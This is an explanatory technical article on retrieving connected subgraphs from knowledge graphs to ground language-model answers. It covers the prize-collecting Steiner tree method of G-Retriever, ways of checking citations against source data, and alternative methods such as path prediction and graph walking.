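# Retrieving a subgraph to ground a language model's answer and check it against source data

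## Graphs, retrieval and what it takes to check an answer

Subgraph retrieval gives a large language model facts to answer from. A program searches a graph, which is a network of linked facts, for a small connected piece relevant to the question, and adds that piece to the model's prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The method is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, though most other forms fetch passages of ordinary text. Graphs are appealing partly because a search can follow a chain of linked facts, and partly because a reader can look up each fact the model cites. But finding a cited fact in the graph does not show that it matches the document it came from, or that the model used it to reach the answer, since a model that already had the answer can add a fitting citation afterwards.

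### Facts as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and of edges, each of which joins two nodes. Here a node usually stands for some entity, such as a film or a person, and an edge carries a label that names a relation. An edge together with its two ends makes a triple, written as subject, relation, object. Four triples are enough to show the vocabulary:

- (Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié)
- (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese)
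- (Borhane Alaouié, occupation, film director)
- (Darlings, performer, Kevin Drew)

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) uses the film *Kafr Kasem* as an example, and *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) uses the album *Darlings*.

A knowledge graph is a collection of triples about named entities, though researchers still dispute the exact definition. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it inclusively as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges. They also note that one can represent incomplete information by leaving out an edge. Anyone who checks answers against a graph has to remember that a missing edge usually means nobody recorded the fact, and only rarely that the fact is false.

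A textual graph is a graph whose nodes and edges carry text. Knowledge graphs are one kind, in which the text is just the names of the entities and relations. In their survey *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also describe graphs whose nodes are whole documents or passages, with edges between those that share keywords or a topic.

A subgraph is a subset of a graph's nodes and edges. It is connected if you can get from any of its nodes to any other by following its edges in either direction. The three triples about *Kafr Kasem* and Alaouié form a connected subgraph. Adding the triple about *Darlings* produces a subgraph that is no longer connected, because no path links the film to the album.

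Each step along an edge is a hop. The question "What nationality is the director of *Kafr Kasem*?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two linked facts. The search starts at the seed entity, which here is the film, the only entity the question names. One hop leads to the director, Alaouié, and a second leads from him to Lebanese. Alaouié links the two facts, though the question doesn't name him. Kang and Li call such a link a bridge entity.

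### Retrieval by similarity, and the fact it misses

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the wider method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turned each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, that places the chunk in a space where related texts lie close together. A partner encoder did the same for the question. The program then took the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's (five or ten during training), and a second model wrote the answer from the question and those chunks. Present systems commonly put all the chunks into one prompt, but the rule for choosing them has changed little. Kang and Li give it as a formula, which in simpler notation scores each passage $p$ by

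$$\text{score}(p) = \text{sim}(\mathbf{v}_q, \mathbf{v}_p)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_q$ is the question's vector, $\mathbf{v}_p$ the passage's, and $\text{sim}$ a measure of how similar the two are. The system keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores.

This formula scores each passage only against the question. Choosing one passage doesn't raise the score of another, as it should for a two-hop question. Suppose one passage identifies Alaouié as the director of *Kafr Kasem*, and another describes Alaouié as a Lebanese film director without mentioning the film. The first ranks high because it shares the film's name with the question. The second shares little with the question beyond the idea of directing, so passages about many other directors can outrank it.

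Bacellar (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, analyses questions of this form. Only the sentence that names the director identifies whose page to retrieve. When Bacellar used the film's passage as a second query, deleting that sentence lowered retrieval performance by 8.6 to 14.1 percentage points. Comparison questions, such as which of two people was born earlier, don't have this problem because they name both people. *StratRAG* (2026), a test set for retrieval, reports the same pattern. A retriever that combined keyword and embedding search returned 67% of the needed passages in its top two results on bridge questions and 88% on comparison questions, though only 17 of the test set's questions were comparisons.

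The missing passage often ranks not far below the cutoff. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) examines 50 questions on which embedding search failed and another method succeeded. Typically, one needed passage ranked near the top and the other ranked between 6th and 90th. A larger $k$ would catch some of these but add many irrelevant passages to the prompt. Re-sorting the results with a better model also helps, but it cannot recover anything the original search left out, as *SeedER* (2026) points out.

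A search along edges reaches Alaouié in one hop from *Kafr Kasem*, however the question is worded, and a search that collects everything within two hops of the film also picks up his nationality. This is the case for retrieving a connected subgraph, but it requires that the graph contain both facts and that they meet at the same node. El Amrani and Galárraga describe a question about a man's father that failed because the graph held the father under two identifiers, one with the family relation and the other with the birth date. The search also has to keep the right edges, since a well-known entity may have thousands.

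Graph-based retrieval has had mixed results. Using MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, Kang and Li measured how often a model received every passage a question needed. Plain similarity search achieved this for 46% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions. Six graph-based methods ranged from 33% to 61% on two-hop questions. On three-hop questions, five of them stayed between 6% and 10%, and the sixth reached 28% by returning nearly five times as much text as plain search. Methods that search again after each intermediate answer did better on two-hop questions, with the best reaching 83%. In one failure, the graph-based system HippoRAG 2 was asked where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed his band. It found Kevin Drew but nothing about the band or Toronto. Most of the graph-based systems use a graph to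 find passages and do not give the model a subgraph, so these figures are only indirect evidence for the approach here, but they are a good reason not to assume that edges alone solve the problem.

### Where the edges come from

People curate some knowledge graphs. For instance, volunteers build Wikidata, and specialists maintain graphs of drugs and diseases. Programs, now often language models, build others by extracting triples from documents. What "source data" means when checking an edge depends on how the graph was built.

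In a curated graph, the source of an entry is the record it was based on, if the curators kept one. In *Cite What You Explore*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a medical graph to predict which diseases a patient will develop after leaving hospital. They label each edge with dates and with the identifiers of the databases that list it and of research abstracts that may support it. They keep an edge that three curated databases list even if no abstract supports it, so a reader who traces that edge may find database entries but no sentence to read.

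Each edge in an extracted graph is an interpretation of a source passage. For example, El Amrani and Galárraga's extraction program can produce the triple (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese) from the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director". The word "nationality" does not occur in the sentence, so the program inferred the relation. The inference is correct here, but such inferences can be wrong, and an answer can then match the graph perfectly and still conflict with the documents.

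### Four questions to ask of an answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful when it meets three conditions: the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. This definition concerns passages. In a graph, an edge comes between the statement and the document, so a reader has four questions to ask. Suppose the system answers "Lebanese" and cites edges for it.

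An existence check looks up each cited node and edge in the graph. A model can write an edge that looks like the others but isn't in the graph, such as one for Alaouié's place of birth, and the check rejects it even if it is true. A stricter version searches only the subgraph the model received, which is closer to the condition that Wallat and colleagues set.

A support check tests whether the cited edges together establish what the answer asserts. The edge from *Kafr Kasem* to Alaouié is real, but on its own it doesn't establish anybody's nationality. An unsupported claim may still be true, so a failed check needs careful interpretation. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) distinguishes unsupported claims from those that the evidence contradicts and those that the graph has no relation to express.

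To check whether the source supports an edge, one follows the edge's provenance, the record of where it came from, and reads the passage or database entry. El Amrani and Galárraga describe a case in which the edges led to the right answer, that the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from India, but the cited text called the film Indian and did not give the director's nationality. They also found the opposite failure in an answer about when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed. The year was right and the sources supported both facts used, but nothing in the derivation established that the company had published the game.

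A dependence test checks whether an answer depended on the retrieved evidence by removing or changing that evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. The test is needed because a model may answer from model memory, meaning what its weights alone can supply. Lewis and colleagues saw this in 2020, when their system was right 11.8% of the time on questions from one set for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Wallat and colleagues use the capital of Germany as an example. A model that already knew "Berlin" and a model that has just read it can produce the same sentence with the same citation, so inspecting the output can't distinguish them.

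It is hard to measure how often a model cites a source that it didn't use to produce its answer. Wallat and colleagues found that this was true of up to 57% of citations in their experiments. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a much smaller model and a control that the earlier work lacked, and found it in roughly one citation in seven on questions answered from Wikipedia. Both studies examined citations of passages, not of graph edges. In a small experiment on graphs, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, found that answers also relied on parts of the graph that the model had visited but never cited.

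Passing one of these checks does not imply passing the one before or after it. For example, an answer can depend entirely on an edge that misreports its source. That answer passes the dependence test but is wrong because the system followed the edge.

### From question to checked answer

Before any question arrives, somebody chooses or builds the graph and indexes it so that a program can find nodes by name or by embedding. To answer the question about *Kafr Kasem*, the system finds the film's node and selects a subgraph around it. Selection methods vary; G-Retriever, a 2024 system, treats selection as an optimisation problem that weighs relevance against size. The system then writes the chosen edges out as text, often one triple to a line, and adds the question and a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts. The model returns "Lebanese" and the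 edges it cites. A program looks those edges up in the graph, and another program, another model or a person judges whether together they establish the answer. The reader, or a tool working for the reader, opens the passage or record behind each edge. Finally, more often in testing than in daily use, someone deletes the nationality edge or changes it to another country, and asks the question again.

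Peng and colleagues put the part of this that comes before the checks into one line of probability. With $a$ for the answer, $q$ for the question, $G$ for the whole graph and $S$ for a subgraph,

$$p(a \mid q, G) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} p(a \mid q, S)\, p(S \mid q, G) \approx p(a \mid q, S^*)\, p(S^* \mid q, G)$$

The exact expression adds up the answer's probability over every subgraph, weighted by how likely the retriever is to pick each one. A real system keeps only one subgraph, $S^*$. It cannot try every candidate, because a graph with only 20 edges already has more than a million subsets of edges, and the number doubles with every edge added. If the edge from *Kafr Kasem* to its director is not in $S^*$, the model has to refuse, guess or answer from memory, and a check that looks only at cited edges will not detect the omission.

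## Selecting a connected subgraph with a Steiner tree

The model can cite only what is in $S^*$, the single subgraph the system selects, so a poor selection limits every later check. *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) proposed a selection rule that later systems still use or adapt. The rule first scores nodes and edges by their similarity to the question, much as ordinary retrieval scores passages. It then looks for a connected subgraph that contains as many high-scoring items as possible without growing too large.

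The second step is the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and a Steiner tree is the tree with the lowest total edge weight that joins a given set of nodes, passing through other nodes where that reduces the total. In the prize-collecting version, each node has a prize, and the tree can skip any node whose prize is less than the weight of the edges needed to reach it.

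### From similarity to prizes

The system indexes the graph once, before any question arrives. SentenceBERT, a pretrained encoder, embeds the text of every node and every edge. When a question comes in, the same encoder embeds it as $z_q$, and the system picks the $k$ nodes and the $k$ edges whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it, meaning that they point most nearly in the same direction:

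$$V_k = \operatorname{argtopk}_{n \in V} \cos(z_q, z_n) \qquad E_k = \operatorname{argtopk}_{e \in E} \cos(z_q, z_e)$$

Like passage search, the method so far has the weakness of scoring each item alone. Edges are even harder to tell apart than passages, because every edge labelled "child" in a knowledge graph has the same vector, whoever the parent is.

He and colleagues then replace the similarities with prizes that depend only on rank. Their text says the top $k$ items get prizes "from k down to 1" and all others get zero, but their formula gives the item at rank $i$ a prize of $k - i$. If ranks start at 1, the formula's prizes run from $k - 1$ down to 0, so the last of the top $k$ items gets nothing. The two versions agree only if ranks start at 0. aiagents4pharma's *PCST*, open-source code modelled on the G-Retriever retrieval script, assigns nodes prizes from $k$ down to 1, while *Align-GRAG*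 (2025), a later system, repeats the $k - i$ formula. Anyone implementing the formula should check where ranks start, because the difference can change which edges the model receives.

Ranking also discards information about how good the matches were. The top node gets the full prize even when nothing in the graph has much to do with the question, so the system always returns a subgraph, whether or not the graph covers the topic.

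### What the optimisation maximises

Given the prizes, the system looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total prize after costs:

$$S^* = \underset{S \subseteq G,\ S\ \text{connected}}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \sum_{n \in V_S} \text{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in E_S} \text{prize}(e) - C\,|E_S|$$

$V_S$ and $E_S$ are the nodes and edges of the candidate subgraph, $|E_S|$ is the number of edges, and $C$ is a fixed penalty per edge that the builder sets. A higher $C$ makes the subgraph smaller.

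A path of $L$ edges without prizes lowers the subgraph's score by $LC$, so it is worth adding only if it reaches prizes that total more than $LC$. With $C = 0.5$, a node with a prize of 3 justifies a path of up to five such edges, and a node with a prize of 1 justifies only one. An edge whose own prize is greater than $C$ is worth adding as soon as the subgraph touches one of its ends, even if the node at the other end has nothing to do with the question.

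The objective has no term for a seed entity. The entity named in the question usually ranks high because its name matches, but the best subgraph can leave it out. The solver library *pcst_fast* accepts a root, a node that the solution must contain, so a builder who can reliably identify the seed entity can force it in. The aiagents4pharma code leaves the root unset by default.

### A worked example

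Consider the question "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" Gregory, the saint who by tradition converted Armenia to Christianity, had a son called Vrtanes, whose son was Husik. As an illustration, take a graph with only four edges and give them round prizes instead of computing similarities:

- (Gregory, child, Vrtanes), prize 1
- (Vrtanes, child, Husik), prize 1
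- (Husik, canonization status, saint), prize 2
- (Gregory, canonization status, saint), prize 2

The question names Gregory and is about canonization, so the node for Gregory has a prize of 3 and the node "saint" has a prize of 2. The nodes for Vrtanes and Husik have no prize because nothing in the question resembles their names.

The first three triples are required to derive the answer. Evidence recall is the share of these required triples that the retrieved subgraph contains, and evidence precision is the share of the retrieved triples that are required. The table shows the value of four candidate subgraphs at three edge costs, with the best in each column in bold.

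| Subgraph | Prizes | C = 2.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory–saint edge only | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | **4.5** | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Both status edges | 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 | 4 | **6** | 8 |
| The three required triples | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| All four edges | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 11 | 1 | 5 | **9** |

At $C = 2.5$, the highest-scoring subgraph is the single edge from Gregory to "saint", with a score of $7 - 2.5 = 4.5$. A model given this edge will probably answer "saint", which is correct, but the evidence is about the wrong person. A reader can verify from it that Gregory is a saint but can learn nothing about his grandchild, so evidence recall and evidence precision are both zero.

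At $C = 1.5$ the two status edges score highest, at $9 - 2 \times 1.5 = 6$. The reader can then verify that someone called Husik is a saint, but not that Husik is Gregory's grandson. The subgraph connects the two men through the node "saint", which they would share with every other saint in the graph. Recall is one in three and precision is one in two.

The subgraph includes the child edges only at $C = 0.5$, where all four edges together are worth $11 - 4 \times 0.5 = 9$. The reader can follow the family from Gregory to Husik and then check Husik's status. Recall is complete, and precision is three in four because the subgraph still includes Gregory's own status.

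No value of $C$ selects exactly the three required triples, because they earn the same prizes as the two status edges but always incur the penalty for one more edge. The selection switches to all four edges when $C$ drops below 1, and the builder cannot infer this threshold from the question.

The example also shows why the off-by-one in the prize formula matters. If every prize above zero were one lower, the child edges would have a prize of zero. At $C = 0.5$, the two status edges would then score 4 and all four edges would score 3, so the family links would disappear from the evidence.

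### Getting edge prizes past a solver

Standard solvers for this problem accept prizes on nodes and costs on edges, but not prizes on edges or negative costs. He and colleagues work around this in two ways. If an edge's prize $P$ is smaller than its cost $C$, they give the solver the reduced cost $C - P$. In the example, with $C = 2.5$, the reduced cost is 0.5 for each status edge and 1.5 for each child edge.

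If an edge's prize $P$ is larger than its cost $C$, subtracting the prize would make the cost negative. The method therefore replaces the edge with a virtual node that has a prize of $P - C$ and is connected to both original endpoints by zero-cost edges. At $C = 0.5$, all four edges in the example become virtual nodes, with prizes of 1.5 for each status edge and 0.5 for each child edge. Adding the prizes of 3 for Gregory and 2 for "saint" again gives a total of 9.

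The four edges form a loop, which a tree cannot contain. After the replacement, the loop has eight nodes, and a tree can include all eight by leaving out one of the free links. When the program translates the result back, every virtual node becomes a real edge, which restores the loop. The subgraph passed to the model may therefore not be a tree. The aiagents4pharma code also adds both endpoints of every selected edge at this stage, so no edge is missing an endpoint.

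Finding the best subgraph exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an approximate method in 1995, and Hegde, Indyk and Schmidt made it much faster in *A Fast, Adaptive Variant of the Goemans-Williamson Scheme*. Each node starts as its own cluster, with its prize as its budget for growth. All clusters with budget left grow outward along their edges at the same rate. When growth from the two ends covers an edge's cost, the clusters merge and combine their remaining budgets. A cluster stops growing when its budget runs out. Once only one cluster is still growing, the solver prunes the branches that aren't worth keeping.

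In the example at $C = 2.5$, Vrtanes and Husik have no budget, so they stop at once. Gregory and "saint" grow towards each other along an edge of reduced cost 0.5 and meet when each has used 0.25 of its budget. Only one growing cluster remains, so the growth stage ends with a single edge, as in the table.

The original method's running time grows at least with the square of the number of nodes, so a graph with a million nodes would need more than a trillion steps per question. The faster version's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges. Hegde and colleagues' slowest benchmark case, with about 340,000 edges, took 1.3 seconds on a laptop from 2010.

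The price is that the result may not be the best subgraph. Hegde and colleagues prove a bound on a slightly different quantity, the cost of the chosen edges plus the prizes left behind:

$$c(T) + 2\pi(\overline{T}) \le 2c(T_{\text{OPT}}) + 2\pi(\overline{T}_{\text{OPT}})$$

Here $c(T)$ is the cost of the tree that the solver returns, $\pi(\overline{T})$ is the total prize it misses, and $T_{\text{OPT}}$ is the best tree. The tree that minimises cost plus missed prizes also maximises prizes minus cost, but the guarantee for the first objective doesn't apply to the second. Suppose the prizes add up to 10 and the best tree collects them all at a cost of 6, for a net value of 4. A tree that collects them all at a cost of 10 still satisfies the bound, but its net value is zero.

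That is a worst case, and the solver may well find the optimum on small graphs. If a required triple is missing, computing the objective by hand for the expected subgraph can show why. If that subgraph scores higher than the one returned, the solver failed to find it, but if it scores lower, the problem is in the prizes or the edge cost.

### Edges that share a label

The worked example gives each status edge the full prize of 2, but the aiagents4pharma code divides the prize among edges that are equally similar to the question. Such ties are normal in a knowledge graph because all edges of one relation have the same text. If the prize were divided this way, the status edges would get 1 each and the child edges 0.5 each. At $C = 0.5$, each child edge would have a net value of zero, so whether the family links reached the model would depend on how the solver settled ties between equally good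 subgraphs.

If the highest edge prize is below $C$, the code also lowers the edge cost to just under that prize, so that at least one edge is worth selecting. Suppose $k$ is 5 for edges and 20 edges share the best-matching relation. Each edge gets a prize of $5/20 = 0.25$, and the edge cost drops from 0.5 to about 0.249. All 20 edges now have prizes slightly above their cost, and an edge with no prize costs about half of what the builder intended. The edge cost therefore limits the subgraph's size least when the best-matching relation is common, which is also when that relation can add too many edges.

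### Settings and results from 2024

He and colleagues tested the method on three existing question sets. WebQSP has 4,737 questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph that has since closed. SceneGraphs describes the objects in images and how they relate, and ExplaGraphs contains small graphs of common-sense arguments.

| Dataset | Average graph | k (nodes) | k (edges) | C | Tokens before | Tokens after |
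|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 1,371 nodes, 4,252 edges | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 100,627 | 610 |
| SceneGraphs | 19 nodes, 68 edges | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1,396 | 235 |
| ExplaGraphs | 5 nodes, 4 edges | 0 | 0 | none needed | whole graph kept | whole graph kept |

The reduction on WebQSP, from about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text for language models) to 610, left an average of 18 nodes per question. It started from the part of Freebase supplied with each question, which contains only facts within two hops of the entities that the question mentions. A system that works on a full graph has to find these seed entities and extract their neighbourhood itself, or run the solver on everything.

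The model that answered the questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, could not take 100,000 tokens as input. Many current models can, so fitting the graph into the prompt is no longer the main reason to select a subgraph. Selection still helps people check the evidence, because they can realistically read 18 nodes but not 1,371.

To see how much $k$ matters, He and colleagues varied it on WebQSP and measured Hit@1, the share of questions for which the model's first answer is right:

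| k | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.704 |

They explain the peak at 10 by saying that a small $k$ omits needed facts and a large one distracts the model. That is plausible, but the whole range is under three points, and their main WebQSP result had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across training runs. Raising $k$ also raises the top prizes relative to $C$, in addition to admitting more candidates. At $C = 0.5$, the best node's prize outweighs a path of up to 39 unprized edges when $k = 20$, against five when $k = 3$, so it makes sense to tune $C$ along with $k$.

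It is harder to say how often the method retrieves the right evidence. The preprint of *G-Retriever* counts a retrieval as successful if the subgraph contains the correct answer. By this measure, the Steiner tree succeeded on 70.49% of WebQSP questions, compared with 60.81% for KAPING, an earlier method that scores each triple separately by its similarity to the question and picks the top $k$.

The first of these figures is suspicious because it matches, to the second decimal, the Hit@1 that the same preprint reports for the full system with its language model left unchanged. The first figure should measure what the retriever found, whereas Hit@1 measures what the model answered. A chance match is unlikely, since the Hit@1 is an average over several training runs and the selection step involves no training. A copying error seems more likely, though He and colleagues don't comment on the match.

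The published version, from the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, no longer contains this comparison. In its place He and colleagues report Hit@1 for four ways of selecting evidence, all with $k = 5$:

| Selection method | Hit@1 on WebQSP |
|---|---|
| Steiner tree | 66.17 |
| Top nodes and the shortest paths between them | 55.20 |
| Top triples, chosen separately (KAPING) | 52.64 |
| Top nodes and all their neighbours | 49.82 |

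The Steiner tree leads by 11 points or more here, which is better evidence for the method but doesn't show that connectivity is the reason. Shortest paths also connect the top nodes wherever a path exists, yet they score only slightly higher than separate triples. The methods also differ in whether they use edge similarity and in how much text they return, and He and colleagues don't report the length of each method's output.

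The same paper also reports that the model scores 61.16 when given only the question, without a graph. If the set-ups are comparable, and the KAPING score matches the one for an untrained model, then three of the four methods produced worse answers than the model's memory alone. The Steiner tree improved on memory alone by five points. The model may therefore have reached most of its correct answers with little help from the evidence, so the score can't replace a test of retrieval.

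Whatever the true figure was, the preprint's measure is too lenient. It would count all three winning subgraphs in the Gregory example as successes because they contain "saint", even though one has no required triple. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure, the number of triples in the correct answer's subgraph that a system retrieves.

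### What connectivity buys and what it costs

He and colleagues argue for a connected subgraph mainly because it includes bridge nodes, even those that don't resemble the question. They illustrate the method with a question about the name of Justin Bieber's brother. Freebase records the relationship through an unnamed node, m.0gxnnwp, which is joined by one edge to Justin Bieber and by another to Jaxon Bieber. The identifier doesn't resemble any question, so a similarity search over nodes would never select it. But the sibling edges on either side do match the question, so the tree includes them and the node between them.

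The same would happen to Borhane Alaouié in the *Kafr Kasem* question, because the edges "director" and "nationality" both match the question and meet at his node. A connected subgraph is more useful to a reader than a list of separate triples because it shows the link between the film and the nationality, so the reader can check each step.

But the objective favors any connection with a low enough total weight, whether or not it belongs to the reasoning. The two status edges in the Gregory example meet at "saint" but are not evidence about his family. Nodes such as "male" or "Canada" can join unrelated people in the same way.

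Another demonstration in *G-Retriever* uses the question of what else Benjamin Franklin invented. The subgraph has 9 nodes and 14 edges. Ten of the edges link Franklin to the stove, bifocals, the lightning rod or the glass harmonica, and each invention appears at least twice because Freebase stores the relation in both directions. The other four are stray links to a painting, a book, a node about Franklin having worked with Thomas Jefferson, and Prokop Diviš, whom Freebase also lists as an inventor of the lightning rod.

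The model's answer embellishes two of these, describing Franklin and Jefferson as working on the lightning rod together and Franklin and Diviš as collaborators. No edge supports either claim. The user had asked for an engaging educational tour, which invites embellishment, so this isn't a typical factual answer. All the nodes involved are real, so a check that only looks up nodes in the graph would not flag either claim.

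Comparison questions don't need a connected subgraph, since two birth dates are enough to tell who was born earlier, even if nothing links the two people. If the graph connects them only through a long path, the solver has to include the irrelevant path or drop one of the people. *pcst_fast* can return more than one connected piece, which would solve this, but the default in the aiagents4pharma code is one, and the objective in *G-Retriever* requires one.

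### Later changes to the selection step

Some later systems keep the rule but change its settings. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports a search over settings that selected $k = 15$ for nodes, $k = 20$ for edges and a cost of 0.5. These values of $k$ are several times He and colleagues' defaults for WebQSP, so those defaults are a poor guide for a different graph.

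Other methods use the tree as a preliminary subgraph. *Align-GRAG* passes it to later steps for further processing. *AGRAG* (2025) starts from the tree with the lowest total edge weight that joins the relevant facts, then adds an edge if its ratio of weight to relevance is lower than that of the subgraph so far. The paper gives an example of how the initial tree can be too small. The tree contains only two facts, (Kidney, Work, Kidney cancer) and (Kidney, Spread, Tumors), from which a model would probably give the wrong answer, "Tumors".

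*Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) retrieves more of the graph. It starts from the four nodes most similar to the question and collects the nodes and edges around them, up to three hops away in one version. It then computes the Steiner tree and merges the result with the 200 most similar nodes in the collected area and the edges among them. The three-hop version brings in more noise and more intermediary nodes, but the intermediaries proved critical to the structure. The merge can recover relevant nodes that the tree leaves out, but it gives the reader a much longer list to check, and the merged nodes may not all connect.

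A prize-collecting tree can also drop an item needed to answer the question because it is far away in the graph. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (2026) avoids this by using the classical Steiner tree, which must include every retrieved item. It applies the tree to the graph's schema, which describes what kinds of things can be linked and how, and uses the result to plan a database query. It sets no minimum similarity for retrieved items, so the tree must also include any false matches and whatever is needed to connect them.

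The remaining option is to train a model to select the subgraph. He et al. named trainable retrieval as future work, since their own rule doesn't improve with experience. *Efficient Document Retrieval with G-Retriever* (2025) replaces the Steiner tree with attention, a mechanism that weights nodes and edges by their relevance to the question. *Retrieving Minimal and Sufficient Reasoning Subgraphs with Graph Foundation Models* (2026) keeps a pretrained graph model fixed and trains a small addition that gives each entity a probability of being selected for the question. A trained selector could learn that a question about a grandchild requires two "child" edges, which no setting of $C$ can express. However, it is harder to audit than the Steiner tree, where anyone who has the prizes and the edge cost can redo the sum and see why an edge was included or left out.

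## Other ways to select the evidence, and how they compare

For the question about Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, a language model can write the plan "child, child, canonization status", and a program can follow those labels through the graph from Gregory. The search returns the three required triples, plus the same chain for any other grandchildren in the graph. Without a plan, a system can instead score every triple near the seed entity or let a model explore the graph one hop at a time. The choice affects how often the answer is right and what a reader can inspect.

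### Predicting a path of relations

*Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) describes RoG, a system based on path prediction. A language model fine-tuned on example questions writes several relation paths, each a sequence of edge labels. A program then searches outward from the seed entity for every chain of edges that matches one of the paths. The same language model or a different one then answers the question from those chains.

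The model writes its paths without looking at the edges around the seed, so the paths can include relations that the graph doesn't have. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which airport to fly into for Rome. A plausible plan uses a relation called "fly into", but Freebase links Rome to its airports through "nearby_airports", so the plan matches nothing.

*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, by Alberto Cattaneo, Carlo Luschi and Daniel Justus, describes a similar failure. The question is who wrote the words of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives. The correct path is "endemic to, anthem, lyrics by", but RoG's training questions never used the relation "endemic to". RoG instead generated "country of origin", "country of citizenship" and "native bird", the last of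 which doesn't exist as a relation. Several of its paths ended correctly with "anthem, lyrics by", but none began correctly, so the search returned nothing.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024), or GCR, ensures that every path the language model writes exists in the graph. Before the model writes anything, a program lists all paths up to a fixed length from the seed entity and stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. The model then writes one token at a time, and GCR allows only tokens that continue a branch of the trie.

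A path can exist in the graph without being relevant to the question. On the warbler question, GCR produced four distinct paths. One went correctly from the bird to Nauru and then to the anthem. The other three went from the bird to a neighboring node, such as its conservation status, and straight back to the bird. The correct path also stopped one hop short of the lyricist, because Cattaneo and colleagues had capped paths at two hops. Listing longer paths took an impractical amount of time, even on graphs already cut down to 30,000 edges.

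Both systems give the reader paths that start at an entity named in the question. Paths are the easiest evidence to check because each edge begins where the previous one ended. But RoG returns every matching path, and there can be hundreds when they pass through a well-connected entity.

### Scoring every nearby triple

SubgraphRAG, the system in *Simple Is Effective* (2024), needs no path. It gives each triple in a large neighbourhood of the seed entities a relevance score and keeps the highest. For a triple with subject $h$, relation $r$ and object $t$, and a question $q$,

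$$p\big((h,r,t) \mid q\big) \propto \text{MLP}\big([z_q;\, z_h;\, z_r;\, z_t;\, z_\tau]\big)$$

The first four vectors are text embeddings of the question and the three parts of the triple. The last, $z_\tau$, describes where the triple lies relative to the seeds. To compute it, the program labels each seed node 1 and every other node 0, then twice updates each node's vector by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. The MLP, a small neural network, turns the five vectors into a score, and training raises the scores of triples needed to answer the training questions.

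SubgraphRAG can give two "child" edges different scores because their endpoints and positions differ, whereas the Steiner tree method gives them the same score. On the warbler question, the three required triples ranked 5th, 8th and 9th, even though the relation "endemic to" was new to SubgraphRAG as well.

The reader gets a ranked list of triples, 200 by default. The list doesn't mark which triples belong together, and they may not form a connected subgraph. A program can search the list for a chain from the seed to the answer, but it may find the wrong one, such as the edge that labels Gregory himself a saint.

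### Letting a model walk the graph

*Think-on-Graph* (2023) uses a language model as an agent that explores the graph, with no training on the graph. The model starts at the seed entity and keeps the few most promising edges. It then judges whether it has enough information to answer, and if not, it takes another hop from the entities those edges lead to. Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 system built on the same code, also splits the question into sub-tasks and keeps a memory that it updates as it explores.

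The reader can follow the trail of edges that the model kept. *Think-on-Graph* presents this as a main advantage, because an expert who spots a wrong fact on the trail can correct it in the graph. A good trail is short, but walking the graph takes many calls to the model, which has to make a decision at every step. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 22.6 calls per question for Think-on-Graph and 13.3 for Plan-on-Graph on CWQ, a set of more complex questions derived from WebQSP.

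A walk can also discard the answer early, and later steps can't bring it back. Suppose the question is which of a singer's songs won a certain award. The first hop returns a long list of songs, all equally relevant, because the award is still one hop further on. If the model keeps only five songs, it may drop the winner. To avoid this, Hong and colleagues first expand the graph several hops, then pass information from the far nodes back to the near ones before dropping any. With GPT-4 as the model, their system found a correct answer for 87.4% of CWQ questions, compared with 75.0% for Plan-on-Graph, and needed about three calls.

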